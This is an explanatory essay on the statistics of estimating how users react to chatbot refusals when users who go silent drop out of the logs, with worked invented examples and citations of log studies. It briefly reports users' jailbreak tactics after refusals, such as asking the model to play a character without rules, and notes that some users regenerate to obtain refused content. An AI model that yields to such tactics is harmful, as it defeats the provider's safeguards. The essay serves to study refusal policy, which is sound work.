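# Estimating user reactions to AI refusals when silent users vanish from the logs

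## What a chat log records after a refusal, and what it leaves out

A refusal is a response in which an AI model declines all or part of what a user asked for. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which generate text. They refuse some requests because the requests look dangerous or break the provider's rules, and others because the model can't carry them out. A model's refusal policy is the set of rules and training that determines what it refuses and how it words the refusal. Anyone who sets this policy has reason to ask how users react to refusals, because under a strict policy the model turns away people with ordinary questions, while under a loose one it risks helping people do harm.

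Stored conversations are the easiest evidence to collect. An analyst finds the refusals, reads the user's next message, and notes whether the user complained, rephrased the request or moved on to something else. But many users don't reply, so the analysis describes only those who do. Survey researchers call this problem nonresponse, and medical researchers face it when patients drop out of a trial. How much it matters for refusals depends first on what a chat log contains.

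### How a log stores a conversation

At its simplest, a conversation is an ordered sequence of messages, each with a role (user or assistant) and a text. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, base their formal definition of refusal on this structure and put the developer's standing instructions before the messages. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, a study of whether refusals make people stop writing, numbers the messages as turns. Turn 1 is the user's request, turn 2 is the assistant's response, and turn 3 is the user's follow-up, if there is one.

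In one of Kireyev's records, a user asked GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, for a synopsis of an invented television episode based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused at turn 2, and the record ends there. The same request opens ten conversations in that sample, nine of which end with a refusal at turn 2. A single transcript can't show whether ten people sent it or one person kept trying in new chats.

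Chat logs vary in what they record besides the text. Kireyev used two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a research demonstration site, gives the model's name, the language and the number of turns, but no times or user identifier. WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations, adds timestamps and a hashed IP address, a scrambled network address that lets researchers see that two conversations came from the same place without revealing where.

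Researchers may even have to reconstruct where a conversation begins and ends. In *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the server stored each exchange separately, along with the history that preceded it. The researchers joined about 2.7 million exchanges into roughly 1.05 million conversations by matching histories, IP addresses and browser headers, and they loosened the address match where a user's address changed midway. A missed match would split one conversation in two and make the user appear to have gone silent after the first part. About 41% of the conversations contain more than one exchange, so most end after the first response, whether or not it was a refusal.

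*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chats that participants handed over, describes each conversation in ChatGPT's export files as a branching tree. Regenerating a response or editing an earlier message creates a new branch beside the old one. To obtain a single thread, the researchers kept the branch that was current at export or, failing that, the deepest one. This procedure would usually discard a refusal that the user had replaced by regenerating the response.

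### What counts as a refusal, and who decides

Studies define refusal differently. Von Recum and colleagues include responses that decline only part of an instruction, and they separate cases where the model should not comply from cases where it cannot. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, grade responses as full compliance, partial compliance (the response delivers a recognisable part of the task) or non-compliance, then sort the non-compliant responses by the reason the model gave. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, 70% of non-compliant responses cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. Lack of ability would probably account for a larger share in ordinary traffic, since Li and colleagues chose their prompts for being harmful. The reason may well affect the user's reaction, because being told that a file will not open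 is a different experience from being told that one's request is wrong.

The term "partial refusal" can mislead because studies classify responses differently. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for a response that complies but adds a disclaimer or an ethical remark. Li and colleagues judge by whether the model carried out the request, so they would count a complete answer with a warning attached as full compliance. Two studies of partial refusals could therefore have almost no cases in common.

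Some refusals never appear as a message from the model. In 2% of Li and colleagues' cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned an error. Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), and received error codes from both GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek. A log that keeps only messages could end with the user's request, and a search through the model's responses would miss the refusal. Dai and colleagues also received responses that failed to reproduce the text without stating a refusal, and they left these out of their refusal rate. The stated reason for a refusal is not always reliable either. GPT-4.1 cited length in 103 of its 166 refusals in the first round, but it sometimes gave the same reason when it returned a shortened text.

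Logs are too large to label by hand, so researchers use lists of tell-tale phrases, trained classifiers, or a judge model, which is a second language model that applies a written definition to each response. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) tested six published detectors against human labels and found that they caught between 0.4% and 94.1% of the non-compliant responses. The spread may be narrower on chat logs, because the study used training data for language models and its definition of non-compliance included answers such as "the passage does not say", which phrase lists were not built to find. The paper's judge model was also unstable. Of the responses it flagged at least once in five passes, it flagged fewer than half in all five.

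Agreement looks better on responses to harmful requests. Li and colleagues' judge matched the human label for compliance in 95 of 100 cases. Kireyev's two labelling models, a small OpenAI model and an open classifier called WildGuard, agreed on 89% of first responses. Responses that fall between refusal and compliance seem harder to label. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human annotators split over responses that ask for clarification, or that state a limitation and then help in part. In one of Kireyev's samples, from GPT-4o-mini, WildGuard labelled 82% of the responses that the main procedure had labelled as refusals as compliance. This matters for the study of silence because someone who received part of what they wanted may have left satisfied, and a broad definition of refusal counts that person among the silent users.

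### What silence after a refusal can mean

When a correctly labeled refusal is the last message on record, a transcript without user identifiers, branches or later activity doesn't show how the user reacted or what they did next. They may have given up in annoyance, or the explanation may have satisfied them. They may have opened a new chat and tried again, edited the request, regenerated the response, or taken the question to another company's model. A phone call or a lost connection may have interrupted them before they could type anything. Their reaction could be anything from contentment to anger, and an interrupted user may not have had one.

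Retrying in a new chat is common enough to matter. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, linked prompts across conversations. It found that 17% of sensitive prompts sent after a refusal repeated the earlier text within two hours, compared with 8% of those sent after other responses. Among users who retried in both places, the repeated prompt avoided refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the old one. The 17% is a share of prompts sent, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of silent users tried again. The repeated prompts do show that some conversations that look abandoned belong to people who were still working on the same request.

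Kireyev gives a case from WildChat in which the same hashed address sent the same prompt, apart from one blank character, in two conversations within a month. The model refused in one conversation, which the user abandoned, and answered in the other, which the user continued. If the refusal came first, the user who went silent later got an answer, and the evidence is in another conversation in the same log.

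Linking conversations by address is only a partial solution. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which traces how people's use of chatbots changes over time, first removed addresses that looked like shared networks because they appeared in too many countries, states or languages, or had an implausible number of conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. The paper still advises caution about any user-level result.

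The same mistake occurs outside refusals. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes a commercial design assistant in which users who exported their work from the chat entered a new session once they left the chat screen. Counting by session therefore recorded them as having abandoned the task.

People seldom say they are leaving, so it is rarely clear from a transcript why the conversation ended. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings.

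| Conversations searched | Total | With a farewell | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, an early general chatbot | 2,650 | 615 | 23.2% |
| Flourish, a wellness companion | 20,810 | 2,399 | 11.5% |
| One-week study of a companion and loneliness | 2,198 | 259 | 11.8% |

The search covered whole conversations, so it also counted people who said goodbye and then stayed, and it missed farewells in unusual words. In the third set, a fixed fifteen-minute session limited the length of conversations. None of the three sets concerns refusals, and two involve companions, with whom people might be more polite than with a tool. Farewells also became more frequent as conversations grew longer, which suggests that they would be rare after a refusal at turn 2. Consistent with this, only 2.8% of the follow-up messages containing text after a refusal in Kireyev's data were thanks, closing remarks or small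 talk. A user who does say goodbye after a refusal has sent a follow-up message and therefore counts as a replier.

### Three ways for a reaction to be missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. To apply these classes to refusals, let T = 1 if the model refused. Let R = 1 if the user then sent a follow-up message and R = 0 if the user stayed silent. Y is the user's reaction, say 1 for dissatisfied and 0 for not. X is everything the log records about the conversation up to and including the refusal, such as the topic, the hour or the type of device.

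Reactions are **missing completely at random** if the chance of a reply depends on neither the reaction nor anything in X:

P(R = 1 | Y, X, T = 1) = P(R = 1 | T = 1)

If the only thing that stopped people from replying were a server fault that struck refused conversations at random, the repliers would be a random sample of everyone refused, and their average reaction would need no correction.

They are **missing at random**, a confusing name for a weaker condition, if silence is unrelated to the reaction among users alike in what was recorded:

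P(R = 1 | Y, X, T = 1) = P(R = 1 | X, T = 1)

Suppose people on phones reply less often than people on desktop computers because typing is a chore, but within each group, annoyed users reply as often as contented ones. If the log records the device, an analyst can study each group separately and then combine the results according to each group's share of all users, silent ones included.

Reactions are **missing not at random** if the chance of a reply still varies with the reaction Y among users who share the same X. For example, among people who used the same device, made the same request and read the same refusal, the angriest may be the most likely to close the window, in which case the replies overstate how contented users are. The replies understate it if contented users leave and angry ones stay to argue. Both patterns are plausible for chatbots, so neither the direction nor the size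 of the error is obvious.

We cannot tell from the recorded messages alone whether reactions are missing at random or missing not at random, because that would require the reactions of silent users. The answer also depends on what the log records. Suppose users refused late at night are both more irritable and more likely to stop writing, and that within any given hour silence is unrelated to the reaction. The reactions are then missing at random in WildChat, which includes timestamps, but the same reactions would be missing not at random in a log without timestamps, such as the LMSYS release.

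### Censored and truncated records

When a user goes silent after a refusal, the logs may contain a censored record of the conversation or omit it entirely. In a censored record, the analyst can see what the user asked and that the user didn't reply, but not what happened later. In a truncated sample, the conversation is missing, and the analyst may not know it existed. A study that includes only conversations with at least two user messages truncates its sample this way. Discarding branches of a conversation can also remove a refusal from the data, even if the user happily continued from the regenerated response.

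With censored records, an analyst can calculate the reply rate r, the share of refused conversations that contain a follow-up message, and can compare the requests of silent users with those of repliers. A truncated sample allows neither unless someone recovers the deleted conversations or at least their number. Censoring still causes problems when people stop for reasons connected with the reaction they would have shown. Such censoring is called informative, and the problem grows when researchers follow users through several refusals.

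### Replying is observed, the reaction is not

A complete log of refused conversations records R for every conversation, because the absence of a follow-up message is itself an observation, but it does not record Y for all of them.

| Quantity | Repliers | Silent users |
|---|---|---|
| T, whether the model refused | recorded | recorded |
| R, whether the user replied | recorded as 1 | recorded as 0 |
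| Y, the user's reaction | sometimes legible in the message | missing |

The first two rows assume that the log could have captured a reply. Kireyev dropped one OpenAI model, o1-mini, because all its WildChat conversations stopped at turn 2. Users' choices are very unlikely to have produced such a uniform pattern, so R = 0 carries no information about users in those conversations.

The last row includes "sometimes" because a reply need not contain a reaction. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked a chatbot what to buy. Twenty-three of the conversations contained a second user message, but in five of these the later messages concerned another task, which left 49 of the 67 episodes with no follow-up on the purchase. In Kireyev's data, 13% of the follow-up messages after refusals were empty. In the sample where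 empty messages were most frequent, users could send one to get a new response from the model, often containing what it had just refused to provide. These users re-engaged (R = 1) but wrote nothing that could be used to infer Y.

A study of whether refusals stop people from writing can therefore use every refused conversation in a complete log. Kireyev's study is an example, and he notes that his outcome measures continued interaction, not satisfaction. A study of whether refusals leave people dissatisfied has to account for users whose reactions the log doesn't record. Dropping them from the average amounts to assuming that they felt, on average, the same as those who replied.

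## How dropping silent conversations changes the answer

An analyst who leaves out silent users can correctly estimate how repliers reacted. But the people who commission such a study usually want to know something broader, such as how everyone the model refused felt, whether an answer would have left those people happier, or which of two refusal policies to adopt. Each of these questions has its own estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including whom it covers.

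### Four quantities behind one question

The average reaction of repliers is the only one of these quantities that an analyst can measure directly from follow-up messages. It is written E[Y | T = 1, R = 1], meaning the average of Y among refused users (T = 1) who replied (R = 1). Because Y = 1 for a dissatisfied user, this average is the share of repliers who were dissatisfied. Someone planning how a chatbot should handle complaints might need this number.

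The average reaction of all refused users, E[Y | T = 1], also includes the people who closed the window. A provider who wants to know whether refusals leave people unhappy would naturally want this average, but the log lacks Y for many refused users.

Neither average isolates what the refusal did. Some people who ask for something difficult or risky would have disliked the answer too. The effect of refusing instead of answering is therefore a comparison between each refused user's reaction and the reaction the same user would have had to an answer:

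E[Y(refused) − Y(answered) | T = 1]

Nobody can observe the same person's reactions to both a refusal and an answer, so the analyst has to compare refused users with similar users whom the model answered. Kireyev estimates a quantity of this form, but uses the follow-up message R instead of the reaction Y.

A provider choosing between two refusal policies needs to estimate the average difference in reaction, E[Y(policy A) − Y(policy B)], across everyone who sends a request. Looking only at refused users can mislead if the policies refuse different requests. Suppose a provider stops refusing harmless medical questions. The remaining refusals concern more dangerous requests, whose senders may be angrier on average. Average dissatisfaction among refused users could then rise even though the model refuses fewer people and leaves fewer unhappy. If two policies refuse the same requests and differ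 only in wording, comparing refused users is enough.

### When a departure is what the policy intended

None of the four quantities measures the harm that a refusal prevents. That harm depends on what the person would have done with the answer and whether they found it elsewhere, and chat logs rarely contain either.

User reactions can conflict with preventing harm. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to act out requests to a chatbot, some with a harmless motive and some with a malicious one, and to rate each response on scales such as satisfaction and frustration. Participants preferred full compliance whichever motive they were assigned, so a provider who set policy by these ratings alone would refuse nothing. Those with a malicious motive also reacted worse to a justified refusal than those with a harmless motive did to a mistaken one. Participants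 were only pretending to be malicious, and the researchers could not check that they stayed in role, so the size of this difference may not carry over to real use.

Departures are just as ambiguous, because R = 0 whether or not the refusal was appropriate. If someone asks for help tracking a former partner's phone and leaves after the refusal, the policy may have worked as intended. But if a nurse asks for a drug's lethal dose in order to stay well below it, and leaves after the same refusal, the provider has failed a user with a good reason to ask.

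Staying is not always better than leaving, either. In Kireyev's data, about 20% of non-empty follow-up messages used jailbreak tactics after a refusal, compared with 6.5% after an answer. These tactics try to talk the model out of its rules, for example by asking it to play a character who has none. A provider could therefore raise the reply rate by making refusals easier to get around.

The wording of a request does not always show which kind of departure it was. Zheng and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral requests, including one for classic jokes that the user wanted either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to reuse offensively. An analyst who sees only the request can't tell these users apart. Labelling requests as clearly harmful, clearly harmless or uncertain is still useful, as is reporting replies and reactions separately for each group. Otherwise, a fall in average dissatisfaction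 could come from answering more harmless requests or more harmful ones, and the average would not show which.

### The bias of a repliers-only average

How far the repliers' average lies from the average over all refused users follows from simple arithmetic. Everyone in the calculation has received a refusal, so we can leave out the condition T = 1. A share r of these users replied and a share 1 − r stayed silent. The overall average weights the two groups by their size:

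E[Y] = r × E[Y | R = 1] + (1 − r) × E[Y | R = 0]

Subtracting both sides from the repliers' average gives the bias:

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = (1 − r) × (E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y | R = 0])

The bias is the share of silent users multiplied by the gap between the repliers' average reaction and the silent users' average. It is zero if everyone replies or if the two averages are the same. Apart from chance differences, the averages are the same when reactions are missing completely at random, but they may differ when reactions are only missing at random. For example, if phone users reply less often and are also unhappier, the repliers' average is too favourable until the analyst corrects for the device.

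We can calculate r from the log but not the gap. Survey researchers have long had the same problem. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of people who did not take part in the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, points out that the nonresponse rate is known but the nonrespondents' average is not. A low response rate does not prove that the bias is large, either. A National Academies chapter on survey nonresponse cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies, which found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias.

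When few users reply, the error in the repliers' average is almost as large as the gap between repliers and silent users. Across the 13 samples in Kireyev's main analysis, 22,242 refusals drew 3,046 follow-up messages, so the reply rate r is about 0.14. If repliers and silent users differed by ten points, the repliers' average would be 8.6 points away from the average for all users. The samples contain only requests that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, and the reply rate may be higher when a model refuses because it can't open a file.

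### Two invented policies

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a provider randomly assigns refused conversations to one of two policies. The model declines in one sentence under the terse policy and gives its reason under the explained policy. Each policy covers 10,000 conversations, each with a different user, and we assume we know how every user reacted.

| Invented example | Terse refusals | Explained refusals |
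|---|---|---|
| Refused conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Repliers | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Dissatisfied repliers | 1,000 (50%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Silent users | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Dissatisfied silent users | 6,400 (80%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| Dissatisfied among all refused users | 7,400 (74%) | 5,000 (50%) |

An analyst who reads only the replies finds 50% dissatisfaction under the terse policy and 60% under the explained one, so they recommend terse refusals. But among all refused users, 74% are dissatisfied under the terse policy and 50% under the explained one.

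The formula accounts for both errors. Under the terse policy, 80% of users are silent and repliers are 30 points less dissatisfied than silent users, so the bias is 0.8 × (50 − 80) = −24 points. Under the explained policy, half the users are silent and repliers are 20 points more dissatisfied, so the bias is 0.5 × (60 − 40) = +10 points. Both errors make the terse policy look better by comparison, so it appears 10 points better than the explained policy when it is actually 24 points worse, an error of 34 points.

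Ordinary user behavior can produce this effect. Many people who get a curt refusal may be annoyed and see no point in replying, so those who stay to retry or change the subject are calmer. An explanation may satisfy many readers, who then leave, while those who disagree with the stated reason have something to argue with.

### Why a larger log does not help

Collecting more conversations does not reduce the bias, because the bias formula does not depend on their number. In the invented example, the estimate from terse repliers is 50%, with the usual 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. If the log were a hundred times larger and users behaved the same way, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, making the analyst more confident in the estimate. But the estimate would still be 50%, and the figure for all refused users would still be 74%.

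Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, summed up the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng's framework splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

f is the share of the population whose values the researcher has, σ is the standard deviation of those values across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between whether a value is recorded and the value itself. For refused conversations, f is the reply rate r, and the product equals the bias formula above. ρ is about −0.27 under the terse policy and 0.20 under the explained one.

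We can restate the error as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen users whose average would typically be equally far off. A random sample of n users from the terse group has an expected squared error of 0.74 × 0.26 / n. Setting this equal to 0.24² gives n ≈ 3.3, so the 2,000 replies from the terse group are about as useful for estimating overall dissatisfaction as the reactions of three or four users picked at random. The 5,000 replies to explained refusals are about as useful as the reactions of 25 random users.

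Losses on this scale occur in real surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, and they estimated that its effective sample size in April was below 10. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully, stayed close to the official figure.

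Matching a sample to the population on recorded traits may not remove the bias either. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 US presidential election whose organisers had matched respondents to American adults on characteristics such as gender and race. Before any weighting by the election result, the sample still underestimated Donald Trump's support. Its 4,222 Texan respondents had an effective sample size of 19 for his vote share, hardly more than the 17 for Wyoming's 88 respondents. Similarly, balancing repliers and silent users in refusal logs on topic, language or device corrects for those characteristics but not for how annoyed people were.

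### Why random assignment does not rescue the comparison

Random assignment in the invented example gives each policy a similar mix of users at the moment of refusal. But the policy affects who replies, so random assignment doesn't protect a comparison limited to users who reply.

The analyst wants to measure how the refusal policy affects users' reactions. The policy's wording also influences whether users reply. Temperament affects replying too, since some users argue with a chatbot more readily than others, and those users may also be quicker to take offence.

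Random assignment makes policy and temperament unrelated at the start, but they become related among users who reply. If a terse refusal draws replies only from the most persistent users, while an explanation also draws replies from milder ones, the analyst is comparing persistent people with a broader group. Their reactions could differ even if the wording had no effect on how anyone felt. Statisticians call replying a collider because policy and temperament both affect it. Restricting the analysis to repliers links policy to reaction through temperament. Adjusting for topic or hour doesn't remove this link, since the log doesn't record temperament.

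*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reports a reversal of this kind. Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a justice on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But when the researchers looked only at participants who placed themselves ideologically close to Eid after reading the biography, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.

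The result reversed because the endorsement changed who felt close to Eid. It made her seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. Researchers make the same mistake when they analyze only the users who replied after a refusal, because the refusal can affect who replies. Montgomery and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be positive or negative and of any size, and that a larger sample doesn't remove it.

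*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) discusses an even closer parallel. Researchers had emailed US election officials a question about voting, under names that suggested either a Latino or a non-Latino white sender. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also compared how friendly the answers were, which left out the officials who didn't reply. Coppock objects that this comparison "de-randomizes" the experiment, because the name had already influenced who replied.

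One of Coppock's remedies is to redefine the outcome so that it exists for everyone, by counting a missing reply as not friendly. On that definition, the Latino names reduced friendliness by 6 points, compared with 3.5 when only actual replies are counted. The equivalent for refusals is to ask whether the user sent a complaint, and for every silent user the answer is no. If every dissatisfied user who replied in the invented example complained, the complaint rate would be 10% under the terse policy and 30% under the explained one. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of complaint rates, but an analyst who read it as a comparison of dissatisfaction would again prefer the terse policy, which leaves more people unhappy.

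Refusals are easier to deal with than Coppock's emails in one respect, because a silent user usually did have a reaction, even though it is missing from the log. The average reaction of all refused users is therefore a meaningful quantity to estimate, at least if we exclude people who were interrupted before they read the refusal. An email that nobody wrote has no tone, just as a patient who dies during a trial has no quality of life at its end. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* analyses this problem.

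### Users who would reply under either policy

A fair comparison would have to use the same group of people for each wording. Each user belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would do under each wording.

| Type of user | After a terse refusal | After an explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Always-replier | replies | replies |
| Replies only to an explanation | silent | replies |
| Replies only to a terse refusal | replies | silent |
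| Never-replier | silent | silent |

Under each policy, the users who reply are a mix of always-repliers, who would reply to either a terse or an explained refusal, and people who reply only to the kind of refusal that policy gives. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) points out that, in experiments generally, the difference between two such mixes is not an average effect for any fixed group. A comparison limited to always-repliers would be fair, because they are the only users who could show their reaction in a follow-up message under both policies.

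Always-repliers, the users who would reply to either wording, are hard to identify because each user receives only one wording. A common assumption helps. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies it to a trial of remote care for older people. If the care never causes a death, anyone who survived without it would also have survived with it. Here, the equivalent assumption is that nobody replies only to terse refusals. All 2,000 terse repliers in the invented example are then always-repliers. Because users were assigned at random, the explained group should also contain about 2,000 always-repliers, mixed in with 3,000 people who replied because of the explanation.

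Suppose also that 600 of those 2,000 always-repliers were dissatisfied, along with 2,400 of the other 3,000, which matches the total of 3,000 in the invented log. Always-repliers would be 50% dissatisfied under the terse policy and 30% under the explained one. The explanation would have lowered their dissatisfaction by 20 points, even though the raw comparison of repliers makes it look harmful. Other splits fit the same log, including some in which the explanation did annoy always-repliers, so an analyst who doesn't know the split can give only a range for the effect.

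The assumption may fail for refusals. Users in Kireyev's GPT-3.5-Turbo sample often sent an empty message to get a new response. Refusals in that sample appeared to increase follow-up messages, and the increase came entirely from shorter refusals, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Still, a one-line refusal is quick to retry, and some users might try again after one but give up after a paragraph of reasons.

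Even a precise answer about always-repliers would cover only part of the population. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, which discusses online health programmes, points out that any effect defined by how people would behave under both treatments no longer describes everyone in the trial. Always-repliers are probably more persistent than other users, and a provider has little reason to choose a policy for their benefit alone.

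### Which conclusions are most exposed

Dropping silent conversations is most likely to distort rankings of refusal wording, because wording can change both how users react and whether they reply. Kireyev's results suggest that it does affect whether they reply. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, shorter refusals reduced follow-up messages by 16.6 percentage points compared with answering, and longer ones by 9.6. The difference is only suggestive, because the margins of error overlap and refusal length was not randomly assigned.

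Studies that asked people directly suggest that they dislike terse refusals. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which users found brief denials more frustrating than informative ones. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rated a bare refusal worst, an explained refusal somewhat better, and a vague, general answer best of the options short of full compliance. If a ranking based on users' replies puts terse refusals first, the analyst should suspect that missing users skewed the result before concluding that people like such refusals.

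Trends after a policy change have the same weakness. If the provider in the invented example moved everyone from terse to explained refusals, dissatisfaction among repliers would rise from 50% to 60%, and a dashboard built on replies would make the change look like a failure, even though actual dissatisfaction would have fallen from 74% to 50%. Adding a comparison group of users whose policy stayed the same removes shifts that affect everyone, such as a seasonal change in topics. It doesn't remove the change in who replies, because, as *Difference-in-differences Design with Outcomes Missing Not at Random* (2024) stresses, the treatment can affect whether users respond.

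Survey researchers disagree about how accurately biased samples show trends and comparisons. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official one in March (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 means identical order) and much better in May (0.78). Replying for the group that ran the survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argued in *Big data, big problems* that the survey performed well for its intended goals and that Meng's framework applies only to estimates of a population average. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also concludes that such surveys may reveal relative patterns when researchers use them appropriately.

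Comparing reactions to refusals across two sets of logs is sound when dropping silent conversations biases both sets equally, because the bias then cancels out. Equal bias is most plausible when the policy and interface stay fixed, as between two ordinary weeks, and least plausible when the comparison is between two refusal wordings. Even if 30% of users reply to each wording, the bias can differ, because those who reply might be mostly angry in one case and mostly contented in the other.

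The share of users who push back is easy to overstate if the percentage counts only those who replied. In Kireyev's data, 78% of non-empty follow-up messages after a refusal retried the request or escalated it, but such messages followed only about 9% of all 22,242 refusals. Complaints made up 8% of non-empty follow-up messages and followed about 1% of refusals. The smaller percentages still miss some resistance, because people who retried in a new chat count as silent.

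Some conclusions hold whatever the silent users thought. If the provider assigns the wording at random and the log is complete, the difference in reply rates is sound, because the provider knows R for every refused user. In the invented example, explanations raise the reply rate from 20% to 50%. The replies also show that at least 1,000 people in the terse group were dissatisfied. Replies can also reveal problems the provider had not thought of. If a nurse writes back and truthfully explains why she needed to know the lethal dose, the policy has turned away at least one legitimate request.

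## Finding where a study loses its silent users

Researchers usually exclude silent users unintentionally, either through a filter adopted for another reason, such as a minimum conversation length, or through a method that judges each response by the user's next message. An audit traces conversations from the raw log to the final sample and counts the refusals that disappear along the way.

### Counting refusals at every filter

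Someone with access to the log can carry out the audit in five steps:

1. Run the refusal detector on every response in the raw log, before any cleaning, and note whether a user message follows each refusal.
2. List every operation between the raw log and the final sample, including any that happen inside a labelling prompt.
3. Work out whether a refusal with nothing after it could pass each operation.
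4. Count the refusals before and after each operation, keeping those with a follow-up message separate from those without.
5. Compare the losses by refusal policy, model and type of request.

Working out what a study's rules could let through takes the most care. A rule such as "at least two user messages" is easy to spot, and it removes everyone who left after the model refused their first request. But a study can keep every conversation and still lose refusals. Suppose a user gets answers to six questions about a medicine, the model refuses the seventh, and the user leaves. The conversation is long enough to pass most filters, but if the researchers label each response by reading the user's next message, they can't label that refusal. The audit therefore has to count refusals as well as conversations.

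The comparison by policy shows whether a filter has changed the mix of refusals. In the invented example of two policies, requiring a second user message leaves 2,000 of the 10,000 terse refusals and 5,000 of the 10,000 explained ones. Terse refusals make up half of the log but only 29% of the sample. From the total alone, readers would learn that 20,000 refused conversations had shrunk to 7,000, but not that most of the missing ones had terse refusals. Researchers need to break the counts down by type of request too, because someone writing a story with a chatbot probably has more reason to carry on after a refusal than someone who wanted a single fact.

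Readers without the log can do part of this from a paper's methods section, which often gives the sample size at each stage and the rule for attaching a label to a response.

### Studies that read the next message

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched a million LMSYS conversations for messages in which users thanked the model, corrected it, asked for clarification or repeated their request. They first removed every conversation with only one user message, since users could only give such feedback in a later message. This left 334,319 conversations, and they used a language model to identify feedback in 115,312 of them.

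That is 34% of the conversations they kept, but only about 12% of the original million. The paper's headline figure, that roughly 30% of chats contain explicit feedback, comes from a hand-labelled sample of multi-turn conversations, so it doesn't describe chats in general. The automatic counts are also rough. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked their method against the hand labels, 43% of the feedback it found was correct, and it missed 42% of the actual feedback.

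Conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 in the whole collection. Some of this gap is automatic, because feedback can't appear before the second user message and a longer conversation offers more places for it. The filter removed two-thirds of the conversations, including every one in which the user asked for one thing, received a refusal and left. The paper doesn't count these conversations, and didn't need to, because its purpose was to collect training examples.

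Later work has kept the same design. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first according to whether it contained feedback on the previous response. The last response in a conversation therefore never gets a label. All 34 WildChat conversations they labelled by hand contain a second user message. Most WildChat conversations don't, so the sample must have come from the longer ones.

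Liu and colleagues also tested whether refusals caused negative feedback. From both LMSYS and WildChat, they sampled 1,000 turns that drew negative feedback, 1,000 that drew positive feedback and 1,000 chosen at random. They clustered the model's responses by similarity to find the refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the share hardly differed between the groups. Liu and colleagues concluded that users tend to give feedback on unsatisfactory answers rather than on refusals.

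The test shows that refusals account for little of the negative feedback in these logs, partly because refusals are rare there. It is much weaker evidence about how refused users react, because a refusal could enter the negative group only if the user stayed to complain. Under the terse policy in the invented example, 6,400 of the 7,400 dissatisfied users left without writing, so 86% of the dissatisfaction could never have reached that group. The paper doesn't say whether the random turns also had to have a user message after them. If they did, both groups contain only users who replied. The test also has too few refusals to tell a rate of 2.5% from one of 3.5%, since 2.5% of 1,000 is only 25.

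### Losing the repliers who did not complain

Some studies also lose a second group, users who replied but whose message showed no clear reaction. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to train a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Each training example needs a follow-up message, so the training data exclude the last response in every conversation. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no explicit view of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

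The researchers later recovered some positive examples from the neutral messages and discarded the rest, which left about 186,000 examples. As a result, the dataset includes users who object to a refusal but probably omits those who calmly change the subject, even though both groups replied.

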